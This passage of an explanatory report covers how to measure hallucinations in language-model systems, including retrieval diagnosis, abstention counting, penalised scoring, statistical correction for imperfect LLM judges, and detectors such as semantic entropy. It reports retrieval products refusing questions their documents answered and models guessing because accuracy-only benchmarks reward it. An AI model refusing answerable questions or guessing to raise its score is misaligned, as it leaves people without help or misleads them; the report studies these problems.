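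Splitting can also change what a claim means. IMDA's first claim is that the customer can get a refund. In the full answer, the refund depends on returning the headphones in time. The claim omits that condition, so a strict judge could mark it wrong. For the charity, shortening "you can appeal within 28 days" to "you can appeal" changes the advice. Before running the judge, someone should compare a sample of the extracted claims with the drafts.

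Finally, a tester has to combine the verdicts. Averaging over claims works even if the judge makes an occasional mistake, but failing the whole output if any part fails requires a much better judge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries, about five sentences each. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of sound sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in 41% of error-free five-sentence summaries.

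### Retrieval failures and ungrounded answers

When a retrieval system gets something wrong, either the search did not find the right passage or the model did not use it properly. IMDA compares this to an open-book exam, where a student may turn to the wrong chapter, or find the right one and misread it. The two failures need different remedies, because a better search will not help if the model does not use the passages it is given.

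To tell the two apart, the tester has to save the retrieved passages along with each answer. Suppose a tenant asks how long she has to appeal, and the charity's current policy gives 28 days:

| Search result | Draft | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 28 days | Sound |
| Current policy | 14 days | Ungrounded generation |
| Current policy | Declines to answer | Wrongful refusal |
| Old policy, giving 21 days | 21 days | Retrieval failure |
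| Repairs policy only | 28 days | Retrieval failure and ungrounded generation |
| Repairs policy only | Declines to answer | Retrieval failure, handled properly |

The tester can score retrieval separately if someone has noted which passages each question needs. Recall is the share of the needed passages that the search returned, and precision is the share of the returned passages that were needed. IMDA suggests putting recall first, because models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant material. If recall is high and the answers are still poor, the search may be returning too much irrelevant material. If a model wrote a question from a particular passage, that passage can count as the needed one, unless another document also answers the question.

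The fifth row of the table is the easiest to miss because its answer, like summary B, is true but unsupported, so it will pass a test against the facts. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) measured how often this happens in commercial products. The researchers uploaded 1,000 web documents, each paired with a short factual question, to retrieval services from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, and asked every question three times. Eighteen of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept the questions for these documents as "canaries", and the only correct response to them was to decline, as in KnowOrNot.

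Google's product answered 53 of the 54 canary trials, even though its instructions told it how to decline. OpenAI's answered 12 and CustomGPT.ai's answered 9. Of Google's 53 answers, 33 were factually correct and would have been marked right in an accuracy test. A model can often answer public trivia correctly from memory, but it has no memory of a charity's internal rules, so answering instead of declining would produce inventions. Eighteen questions are too few to tell whether OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's rates really differ. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though they published their transcripts and judge votes.

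Do Rosario and colleagues also traced individual failures back to the retrieved text. In a third of the CustomGPT.ai product's failures in pilot runs, the search had found the answer but the model refused to give it. A score alone would not have shown whether to fix the search or the model's tendency to refuse.

### Combining the methods: GPT-Legal

GPT-Legal shows how an organisation can use several of these methods together. The Singapore Academy of Law (SAL) and IMDA built it to summarise court judgments on LawNet, a research service that 75% of Singapore's lawyers use, according to IMDA's *Legal research to become more efficient with new large language model*. SAL explains that lawyers use the summaries to decide whether to read the full case. A summary that gets the outcome wrong could therefore lead a lawyer to skip a case she needs.

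Before release, the team scored summaries in three ways. The first was ROUGE, a set of measures of the words, word pairs and longer sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE shows whether the summary uses the expected legal terms, but it is a poor test of truth, as *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* also points out. For example, if the reference sentence is "The court allowed the appeal", the false sentence "The court dismissed the appeal" matches four of its five words, while the accurate sentence "The appeal succeeded" matches only two.

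The second was an in-house version of FActScore, which checked whether each sentence of the summary matched the meaning of the judgment. It flags the dismissed appeal and accepts the paraphrase. Because it scores whole sentences, a long sentence with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. Like any precision measure, it also does not detect a holding that the summary left out.

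People then rated the summaries for factuality and adequacy, to catch subtle errors that the automated scores had missed. They also checked the accuracy of GPT-Legal's own warnings, which highlight paragraphs with weak support in the judgment and names that do not appear in it. IMDA says the evaluations led to improvements, but it does not report the scores, the number of summaries or how closely the raters agreed. The case is evidence that the three methods can be used together, but it does not show how accurate GPT-Legal is.

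Checks of this kind matter even for tools that search legal databases. *Hallucination-Free* (2025) found that commercial legal research products with retrieval still hallucinated at significant rates. One product cited a paragraph of the American bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Singapore's LawNet has since added a question-answering system. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes an independent test of the system's correctness, faithfulness and completeness.

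### Counting abstentions

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. It answers 500 correctly and 100 wrongly, and declines the other 400. Its hallucination rate could be any of three figures:

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Attempted answers | 100 / 600 | 16.7% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 100 / 500 | 20% |

The first is the chance that someone who asks a question receives a false answer. The second is the chance that an answer is false, given that the system offered one, which is what a reader with an answer in front of her needs to know. The third describes how often the system gives a false answer when it has failed to give a right one. (Published benchmarks differ in which they use, a problem for a later section.)

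Suppose an update makes the system decline 100 questions that it used to answer correctly, leaving 400 right, 100 wrong and 500 declined. The first rate, wrong answers as a share of all questions, is still 10%. The second, wrong answers as a share of questions attempted, rises to 20%. The third, wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly, falls to 16.7%, so the system looks better by this measure even though it has become less useful. If the system declined every question, the first and third rates would be zero and the second would be undefined. The only safe practice is to publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers.

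Real models differ enough for this to matter. Kalai and colleagues give results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the more cautious model, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers across all questions. The more cautious model is still wrong more often than right when it does answer.

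The count of abstentions needs checking. Do Rosario and colleagues used a small language model to sort responses into attempts and abstentions, and found in trial runs that it was failing without warning. Its fallback would have scored every abstention as a wrong answer. In the 1,000-question example, this would raise the measured hallucination rate from 10% to 50%.

An abstention can also be right or wrong. The CustomGPT.ai product declined to answer in 11.1% of its trials. Its published percentages imply that roughly 290 of those refusals were on questions whose answers were in its documents, compared with roughly 60 for OpenAI's product. These wrong refusals are omissions, like SmartGuideline's.

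### Does accuracy-only scoring reward guessing?

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason hallucinations survive the later stages of training. A guess might earn a point and an abstention can't, so guessing always gives the higher expected score, however unsure the model is. Developers choose and tune models partly by these scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for an abstention, and the tenth might give it less credit than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

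In the 1,000-question example, suppose the system guesses on the 400 questions it used to decline, and one guess in ten is right. It now gets 540 right and 460 wrong. Accuracy rises from 50% to 54%, but wrong answers more than quadruple.

Kalai and colleagues propose to choose a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Abstentions still score zero. A model that has probability p of being right can expect this score if it answers:

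p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model scores best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, which does not fit the formula.) With a penalty of 3, the system that declines scores 500 − 300 = 200 points, and the one that guesses scores 540 − 1,380 = −840.

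Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in school exams and hallucination research. Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the confidence threshold, so that a model can adjust to it. They want the main benchmarks to adopt the penalty, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while every prominent leaderboard rewards guessing.

Do Rosario and colleagues applied a penalty of 4, equivalent to a threshold of 0.8, to the three retrieval products. Google's product had the highest accuracy at 96.8%, followed by OpenAI's at 94.8% and CustomGPT.ai's at 86.6%. OpenAI's had the highest penalised score at 0.86, followed by Google's at 0.79 and CustomGPT.ai's at 0.77. Much of the change in ranking comes from a second rule, which penalised every answer to a canary question, even a correct one. OpenAI's lead of 0.07 over Google's narrowly missed statistical significance, and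 it would shrink to about 0.02 without this rule. The researchers did not tell the products about the penalty, so the scores measure default behaviour, not the ability to follow a stated threshold.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also argues that right-or-wrong grading in benchmarks rewards guessing. It adds that the human ratings used in fine-tuning can reward guessing too, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

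Developers can also build a penalty into training, but a fixed penalty ties the model to a single threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a developer who weighs errors differently generally has to retrain the model or choose another. The paper proposes training a model to follow explicit confidence targets instead, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues ask benchmarks to test.

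*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports success without penalising wrong answers. In its training, abstaining gets the same reward as a correct answer, and a wrong answer gets nothing. The trained model declined 55.2% of questions in one test set and 27.5% in another, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong. This reward alone should teach a model to decline everything, but a second training term helps to prevent that by discouraging large departures from the original model's behaviour. A benchmark has no such term, so under the same scoring rule a model that never answers would get full marks.

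Penalizing wrong answers can also favor a system that never answers. With a deduction of 1 point per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions on SimpleQA and o4-mini would score −51, while software that always declined would score zero. The two models might have declined more often if the prompt had stated the penalty, but a tester still needs to report how many questions a system answers correctly.

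The scheme also gives every wrong answer the same weight, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They consider it impractical for a general benchmark to match penalties to real harm, because harm depends on how a model is used. The charity has only one use to consider, so it can set a higher penalty for a wrong deadline in an eviction case than for a wrong office opening time.

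## Correcting for judge errors and stating the uncertainty

Suppose the housing charity runs a judge over 2,000 new drafts and the judge flags 240 of them, or 12%. Some flags are false alarms and the judge misses some hallucinated drafts, so 12% is not the hallucination rate. If the charity knows how often the judge makes each mistake, it can estimate the true rate from the flagged share.

### From the flagged share to the hallucination rate

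The flagged drafts are a mixture of hallucinated drafts that the judge caught and sound drafts that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%, so about 187 of the 2,000 drafts are hallucinated. The judge correctly flagged about 149 of them, and its other 91 flags were false alarms.

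If the specificity is 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same 240 flags imply a true rate of 2.9%. Most drafts are sound, so a small change in the false-alarm rate greatly changes how many of the flags are false. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75, with specificity back at 0.95, moves the estimate from 9.3% to 10%.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The paper estimates accuracy instead of the hallucination rate, so its terms are swapped, and its "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. It also shows that the raw figure can be too high or too low. The charity's judge overstates the hallucination rate when the true rate is below 20% and understates it when the true rate is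 above 20%.

A large test set does not remove this bias. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, at 21 levels of true accuracy. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few levels where the two kinds of mistake cancelled out. The interval around the corrected score contained the true value about 95% of the time.

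### Estimating the judge's accuracy from human labels

To find the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the charity needs drafts that both its specialists and the judge have labelled. Suppose it draws another 200 drafts at random from the same work. The specialists label 20 as hallucinated and 180 as sound. The judge flags 16 of the 20, a sensitivity of 0.80, and passes 171 of the 180, a specificity of 0.95. As with the detector, the sample has to include unflagged drafts.

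Both values are estimates from a small sample, and the sensitivity comes from only 20 drafts. Lee and colleagues therefore include three sources of uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − R)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + R² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The judge alone labelled n drafts and flagged a share F of them. R is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The specialists labelled m₀ drafts as sound and m₁ as hallucinated. The 95% interval for R is roughly R plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of its variance.

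If the charity treated 0.80 and 0.95 as exact, it would report 9.3% with an interval from 7.4% to 11.2%. With all three terms, the interval runs from 4.5% to 14.1%. Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Running the judge on a million more drafts would only shrink the margin from 4.8 percentage points to 4.4. To narrow it much further, the charity needs more human labels or a better judge.

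The specialists' labels alone give an estimate of 10% (20 of 200), with an interval from 5.8% to 14.2%. That is slightly narrower than the corrected interval, so the judge's 2,000 verdicts added no precision. Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested there was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the same number of labels for direct human evaluation. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

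### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. In its simplest form, the tester takes the judge's rate on the large sample, adds the human rate on the small sample, and subtracts the judge's rate on the small sample. The judge flagged 25 of the 200 labelled drafts (12.5%), and the specialists marked 10% as hallucinated. The judge's rate on the large sample was 12%, so the estimate is 12% + (10% − 12.5%), or 9.5%.

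A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, weighted to minimize the estimate's variance. The best weight here is about 0.56, so the estimate is 10% + 0.56 × (12% − 12.5%), or 9.7%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialists' 200 labels alone** | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| **Correction for sensitivity and specificity** | 9.3% | 4.5% to 14.1% |
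| **Prediction-powered inference** | 9.5% | 5.7% to 13.3% |
| **PPI++** | 9.7% | 6.6% to 12.9% |

(All four intervals use the same simple approximation. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjustment for small samples, which would widen the second to between 4.4% and 14.7%.)

PPI++ gives the narrowest interval because it uses all the information in the specialists' labels. The correction uses those labels only to measure the judge's mistakes, and leaves out the specialists' finding that 20 of 200 randomly chosen drafts contained hallucinations.

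That fact is useful only if the labelled drafts are typical of the rest. Suppose the charity had instead collected 100 hallucinated and 100 sound drafts, to study the judge's mistakes more closely. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would flag 85 of the 200, or 42.5%, while the specialists would flag 50%. Simple prediction-powered inference would add the 7.5-point gap to 12% and report 19.5%. The correction would still give 9.3%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that held the test set's true accuracy at 50% and varied the labelled set's from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two differed, but the correction was not.

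The charity should therefore use PPI++ when it has labelled a fresh random sample, and the correction when its labelled set is older or has an unusual share of hallucinations. It should also fix the sampling plan in advance, because most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier results do not influence which items people label next, though some newer ones allow this influence.

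*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) presents a method meant to use the judge's verdicts only where they are likely to match a person's. In its test, GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, which left many verdicts to filter out. Other recent papers on imperfect judges include *Noisy but Valid* (2026), *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) and, for small samples, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

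### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new drafts as on the labelled ones, which may not be true, particularly after a change of model. When the charity switched to a model with subtler errors, the detector's sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%. If the judge's sensitivity falls in the same way, then at a true hallucination rate of 5% and a specificity of 95%, it will flag 6.75% of the new drafts. If the charity corrects this figure using the old sensitivity, its estimate will be 2.3%, less than half the true rate.

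Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that such errors can reverse a comparison between two models. He measures a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses at random scores 0. The correction divides by J, so the smaller J is, the more it magnifies any error in the numerator. With a J of 0.25, the error becomes four times as large.

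Fiedler had two judges mark answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. In mathematics, each judge's J was fairly similar for the two models. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, with an interval that included zero. Reusing a judge's sensitivity and specificity on one model's answers to correct the other model's score produced a confident but wrong estimate of which model was more accurate.

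His simulations also include two models with a true gap of 5 percentage points, where the judge's J was 0.3 on one model's answers and 0.6 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same values gave a larger bias than leaving the raw scores alone. PPI++ was much more stable because it used labelled answers from the model under test.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. The values should be reused only if the interval for the difference includes zero, but a small sample can produce such an interval even when there is a real difference. This check reduces the saving, since someone has to label answers from every model. The same caution applies to changes that Fiedler did not test, such as a new type of tenant enquiry or a new version of the judge.

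A negative corrected rate is another warning. If the judge flagged only 4% of drafts, the correction with a specificity of 0.95 would give −1.3%. A judge with that specificity should flag about 5% of drafts even if none contained a hallucination. Chance or an outdated specificity estimate can cause this shortfall. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at zero, which is reasonable for publication, but the tester should still investigate the negative figure.

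### Claims and repeated runs

Even with a perfect judge, there is sampling error, because another set of drafts would contain a different number of hallucinations. The usual formulas for this error assume that items are independent, but claims from the same answer usually aren't. If the search returns an outdated policy, for example, several claims in the letter may be wrong together.

Let ρ be the correlation between errors in two claims from the same answer, and m the number of claims in each answer. This correlation multiplies the variance of the measured error rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. The effective sample size is the total number of claims divided by the design effect.

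Suppose the charity checks 200 letters of 10 claims each, and the correlation between claims in the same letter is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 2,000 claims carry as much information as about 714 independent ones. If 5% of the claims are wrong, the margin of error is 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 1.0 a tester would report if they ignored the correlation.

Longer letters would not help much, because at this correlation a letter gives no more information than five (1/0.2) independent claims, however many it contains. The charity would learn more by checking a few claims in each of many letters than by checking every claim in a few letters.

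The same formula applies to repeated runs. Running a question several times shows how reliably the system answers that question, but much less about how it answers others. If a tester runs 100 questions ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same question is 0.8, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 122 questions asked once.

A tester can use the bootstrap to allow for this without estimating the correlation. The software draws whole letters at random from the sample, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample, and recalculates the error rate. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Fiedler advises drawing the unit that matches the design of the evaluation. For the charity, this means drawing letters with all their claims, and for repeated runs, questions with all their answers.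 The software should draw separately from the human-labelled sample so that the interval also includes uncertainty about the judge. The bootstrap does not work when the sample contains no errors, because every redrawn sample will also contain none.

### Answers that change between days

Repeated runs on a single afternoon can miss changes that happen over weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a 2026 benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers ten weeks of testing. Full Fact's team asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day and marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

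The chatbots tested were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Many of their answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. There were only a few clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, gives details of the findings.

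A test on any one day would have recorded such a chatbot only as right or wrong. Other errors came from old information. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Some answers from Gemini and Claude gave the asylum support rate as £8.86 a week instead of £9.95.

The benchmark is good evidence that answers change, but weak evidence about how often chatbots are wrong in general. Asking five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 7,700 answers, but they cover only 22 questions. Full Fact also chose those questions to include contested civic topics, so they are not a random sample of what people ask.

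An outside tester also cannot easily tell whether an answer changed because of random variation between runs, a different search result or an update to the model. Publishing results can affect later answers too. In a separate trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors over five months, and some chatbots gave corrected answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles.

The charity can separate some of these causes by running each question several times on one day, then repeating this on other days, saving the retrieved passages and the model version each time. If answers vary as much within a day as between days, random variation is the likely explanation.

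### What the SmartGuideline results allow

SmartGuideline, the clinical question-answering system in the MHRA workshop, produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests. Its true rate may still be above zero, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.9%. At that rate, the chance of 333 clean answers in a row would be 0.991³³³, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. When no errors are found, 3 divided by the number of tests approximates this limit.

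MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) adds results for a later version from the developer, AutoMedica. The table combines these with the workshop figures. The percentages in brackets are 95% intervals, or the one-sided upper limit where there were no hallucinations.

| Version and system | Tests | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early SmartGuideline** | 333 | 0 (up to 0.9%) | 35, or 10.5% (7.7% to 14.3%) |
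| **GPT-4o, same round** | 80 | 6, or 7.5% (3.5% to 15.4%) | 0 |
| **Later SmartGuideline** | 436 | 0 (up to 0.7%) | 5, or 1.1% (0.5% to 2.7%) |
| **GPT-4o, same round** | 436 | 23, or 5.3% (3.5% to 7.8%) | 3, or 0.7% (0.2% to 2.0%) |

The two reports give different figures for the early version. The pilot report gives 413 SmartGuideline tests instead of 333, which lowers the omission rate from 10.5% to 8.5%. Since 413 is the sum of 333 and 80, the pilot report may have used the total for both systems by mistake, but neither report explains the difference. Both rates are far above GPT-4o's rate of zero.

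The later version seems to have avoided most of the trade-off between hallucinations and omissions. Part of the improvement came from adding drug information, because many of the doctors' questions were about prescribing and the early version could search only national clinical guidelines. Phrasing still caused some omissions. For example, the system answered a question about signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no response to one about the "referral criteria". A small increase in hallucinations could also have gone unnoticed, because a system that hallucinates on average once in 500 answers has a 42% chance of producing none in 436 tests.

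The tests were not independent, because the developer, AutoMedica, ran them. MHRA expected companies in the pilot to fund their own studies and deliver the testing. Licensed doctors put randomly assigned questions to one of the two systems without knowing which, and people assessed every output by hand. These safeguards make the results better evidence than an ordinary sales claim, but an outside team should repeat the test with its own questions.

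The upper limits also assume that the tests were statistically independent. The early version always chose the most probable next token to keep its answers consistent, so repeating a question would reveal little. If the 333 tests had covered only 100 distinct questions, the upper limit would be closer to 3% than to 0.9%.

AutoMedica tested consistency separately by running 1,000 queries ten times each. The wording varied, but the answers scored 94% and 97% on two measures of similarity in meaning. High average similarity suggests that the general content is stable, but it can hide a rare and dangerous change. Two answers that differ only in whether the dose is 10 or 100 milligrams would score as almost identical.

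MHRA's pilot report treats the omissions as carrying no clinical risk, on the grounds that a doctor who receives no answer has no wrong information to act on. Some participants in its workshop disagreed. The report's view is more plausible for SmartGuideline than for a summary that omits an allergy without any indication, because a doctor can see that SmartGuideline has not answered and look up the guideline herself. But if SmartGuideline wrongly responds that it lacks the information, she may conclude that no guidance exists.

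## Choosing a detector to flag hallucinations in use

When a tenant writes to the housing charity with a new question, nobody has the right answer yet, so a detector relies on indirect evidence. Such evidence includes low token probabilities, disagreement between repeated drafts, or a sentence that the policy documents don't support. The detector turns the evidence into a score and flags any draft whose score passes a threshold.

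*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) groups detectors by the access they need. Black-box detectors need only the output text. Grey-box detectors also need the probabilities the model gave its tokens. White-box detectors need activations, the numbers a model computes internally to produce each token. Customers usually reach commercial models through an API, a connection that returns text and sometimes probabilities but not activations. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis) covers 50 studies, and 34 of the methods in them need only the output, probably because of this restriction. The review leaves out detectors that compare an output with a supplied source, which are the most useful kind for the charity.

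### Token probabilities

The cheapest signal is a by-product of writing the answer. If the model gives "28" a probability of 0.35 and "21" a probability of 0.30, the deadline in the draft is close to a coin toss. Most methods average over the whole answer:

average log-probability = (1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

Perplexity, a common score, is e raised to the negative of this average (using natural logs), so higher values indicate more uncertainty. A four-token answer in which three tokens have a probability of 0.9 and the deadline has 0.2 has a perplexity of 1.62. If the answer has 20 tokens at 0.9 and the same doubtful deadline, its perplexity is only 1.19, barely above the 1.11 for an answer with no doubtful token. The longer the answer, the more averaging hides the one doubtful token that matters, and the charity's letters run to hundreds of tokens.

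An answer can also have low probability because there are several ways to word it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which split the probability three ways although the answer is the same.

These scores need no extra calls to the model, but they need its probabilities. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, requested the five most probable candidates at each position from OpenAI's API and got only one from GPT-5.4, which rules out any score based on the gap between the top two. If an API returns no probabilities, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests running the answer through a separate open model and using that model's probabilities. The resulting score measures how improbable the text is under the second model, not how uncertain the first model was.

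A related method uses one more call to ask the model whether its own answer is true, then reads the probability of "True". Software can also ask the model to state its confidence, but Li and colleagues found this generally less informative than comparing several answers.

### Agreement among repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, is the origin of many black-box detectors. It assumes that a model with reliable information about a subject will give much the same answer each time, while invented details will change. One version works like this:

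1. The software keeps the answer that it is about to send.
2. It puts the same question to the model several more times, with random sampling switched on.
3. An entailment model compares the kept answer with each new one. This is a small language model that decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.
4. The score is the share of new answers that contradict the kept one, as *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) defines it.

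Some versions use less compute by comparing words instead of running an entailment model. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval*, for example, scores each word by how often it or a close synonym appears across the samples.

The method needs only text, but each sample takes as much computation to generate as the original answer. The samples must also vary, so for a system without random sampling, such as the early SmartGuideline, a detector would have to draw its own samples with different settings.

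Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Suppose a tenant asks how long she has to appeal, and the software draws ten answers. It puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "28 days" and "You have four weeks" belong together. Six answers say 28 days, three say 21 and one says 14. With p(C) as the share of answers in cluster C, the score is:

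semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) × ln p(C)

= −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1)

= 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The score would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30, if each meant something different. The charity would use labelled drafts to choose a threshold between these values.

This version counts the answers in each cluster, so it needs only their text. The full version adds up the answers' probabilities instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

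The entropy of 0.90 applies to the question, so it is the same whichever answer the charity sends, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores the particular answer. A draft with a 28-day deadline contradicts four of the ten samples and scores 0.4, while one with a 14-day deadline contradicts nine and scores 0.9. Neither method identifies the right deadline, since the largest cluster may be wrong.

Clustering also introduces mistakes. A model asked when a broadcaster's digital service began sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. Because a year does not imply a full date, the entailment check split these answers into two clusters, and the detector flagged a correct answer. Questions with several right answers can cause false alarms in the same way.

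This method requires ten extra answers plus the comparisons. The software compares each new answer, in both directions, with one member of every existing cluster, so ten answers need between 18 and 90 entailment checks. Long text requires more computation. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and drew three new answers to every question. With two questions per claim, a seven-claim biography needs 42 new answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) avoids the extra questions by drawing 25 versions of the whole text and sorting them by whether they support, contradict or leave open the claim under test.

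In the original tests, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a worse score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy computed over wordings instead of meanings reached 0.69. The researchers withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a system that drafts from documents.

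### The error that the model repeats

A detector that looks for disagreement between repeated answers will miss a mistake that the model makes every time. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four small models each factual question three times. When the question was which sport Masahito Noto plays, the three answers were all baseball, although he plays football. The detector would pass these answers because they agree. It would flag the answers about who composed *The Mission*, which were "various", James Horner and The Doors, when the correct answer is Ennio Morricone.

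Drawing more samples does little to help catch errors that a model repeats consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree in 60% of cases. Twenty-five samples will all agree in only 28% of cases, but usually just one or two answers will differ, so the entropy will still be low. A threshold strict enough to flag these errors would also flag many correct answers.

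The mistake may come from the training data, for instance from a common misconception. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) lists four causes of hallucination and argues that only one, wrong knowledge inside the model, usually goes with low uncertainty. But *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) shows that models also make high-certainty errors on questions they can answer correctly, and *HACK* (2025) looks for such errors by rewording a question without changing its meaning. A detector could vary the wording as well as the random seed. This would expose errors that depend on phrasing, but not errors that appear under every wording.

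Retrieval can also cause stable wrong answers. If the charity's search returns the old policy, all ten drafts will say 21 days because they draw on the same wrong page, and they will be as stable as correct answers.

Estimates of how common repeated errors are depend on the definition:

- Darshan and colleagues counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three answers matched. Such errors made up 59% to 77% of hallucinations in three of the models and 16% to 30% in the fourth.
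- Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, required 15 extra samples all to match the original answer. They tested nine sizes of open model on science questions. Errors that vary became much rarer as models grew, while errors that repeat stayed level or rose slightly.
- Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, found that all the sampled answers fell into one cluster for 39% of hallucinated answers to ambiguous questions and for 99% of hallucinated financial summaries.

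The last figure probably overstates the problem, because Pawar and colleagues clustered answers by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) instead of by entailment. Two summaries that differ in one number have very similar embeddings and could easily land in the same cluster. The result is no better for someone running that detector, because the entropy is still zero.

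The trend Tan and colleagues report matters more than any single percentage. If better models mainly make fewer of the errors that vary between responses, a detector based on disagreement will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. Suppose 12 of the 20 hallucinated drafts in the charity's sample are repeated errors. Such a detector would not flag those 12 for staff and would catch at most the other 8, a sensitivity of 40%.

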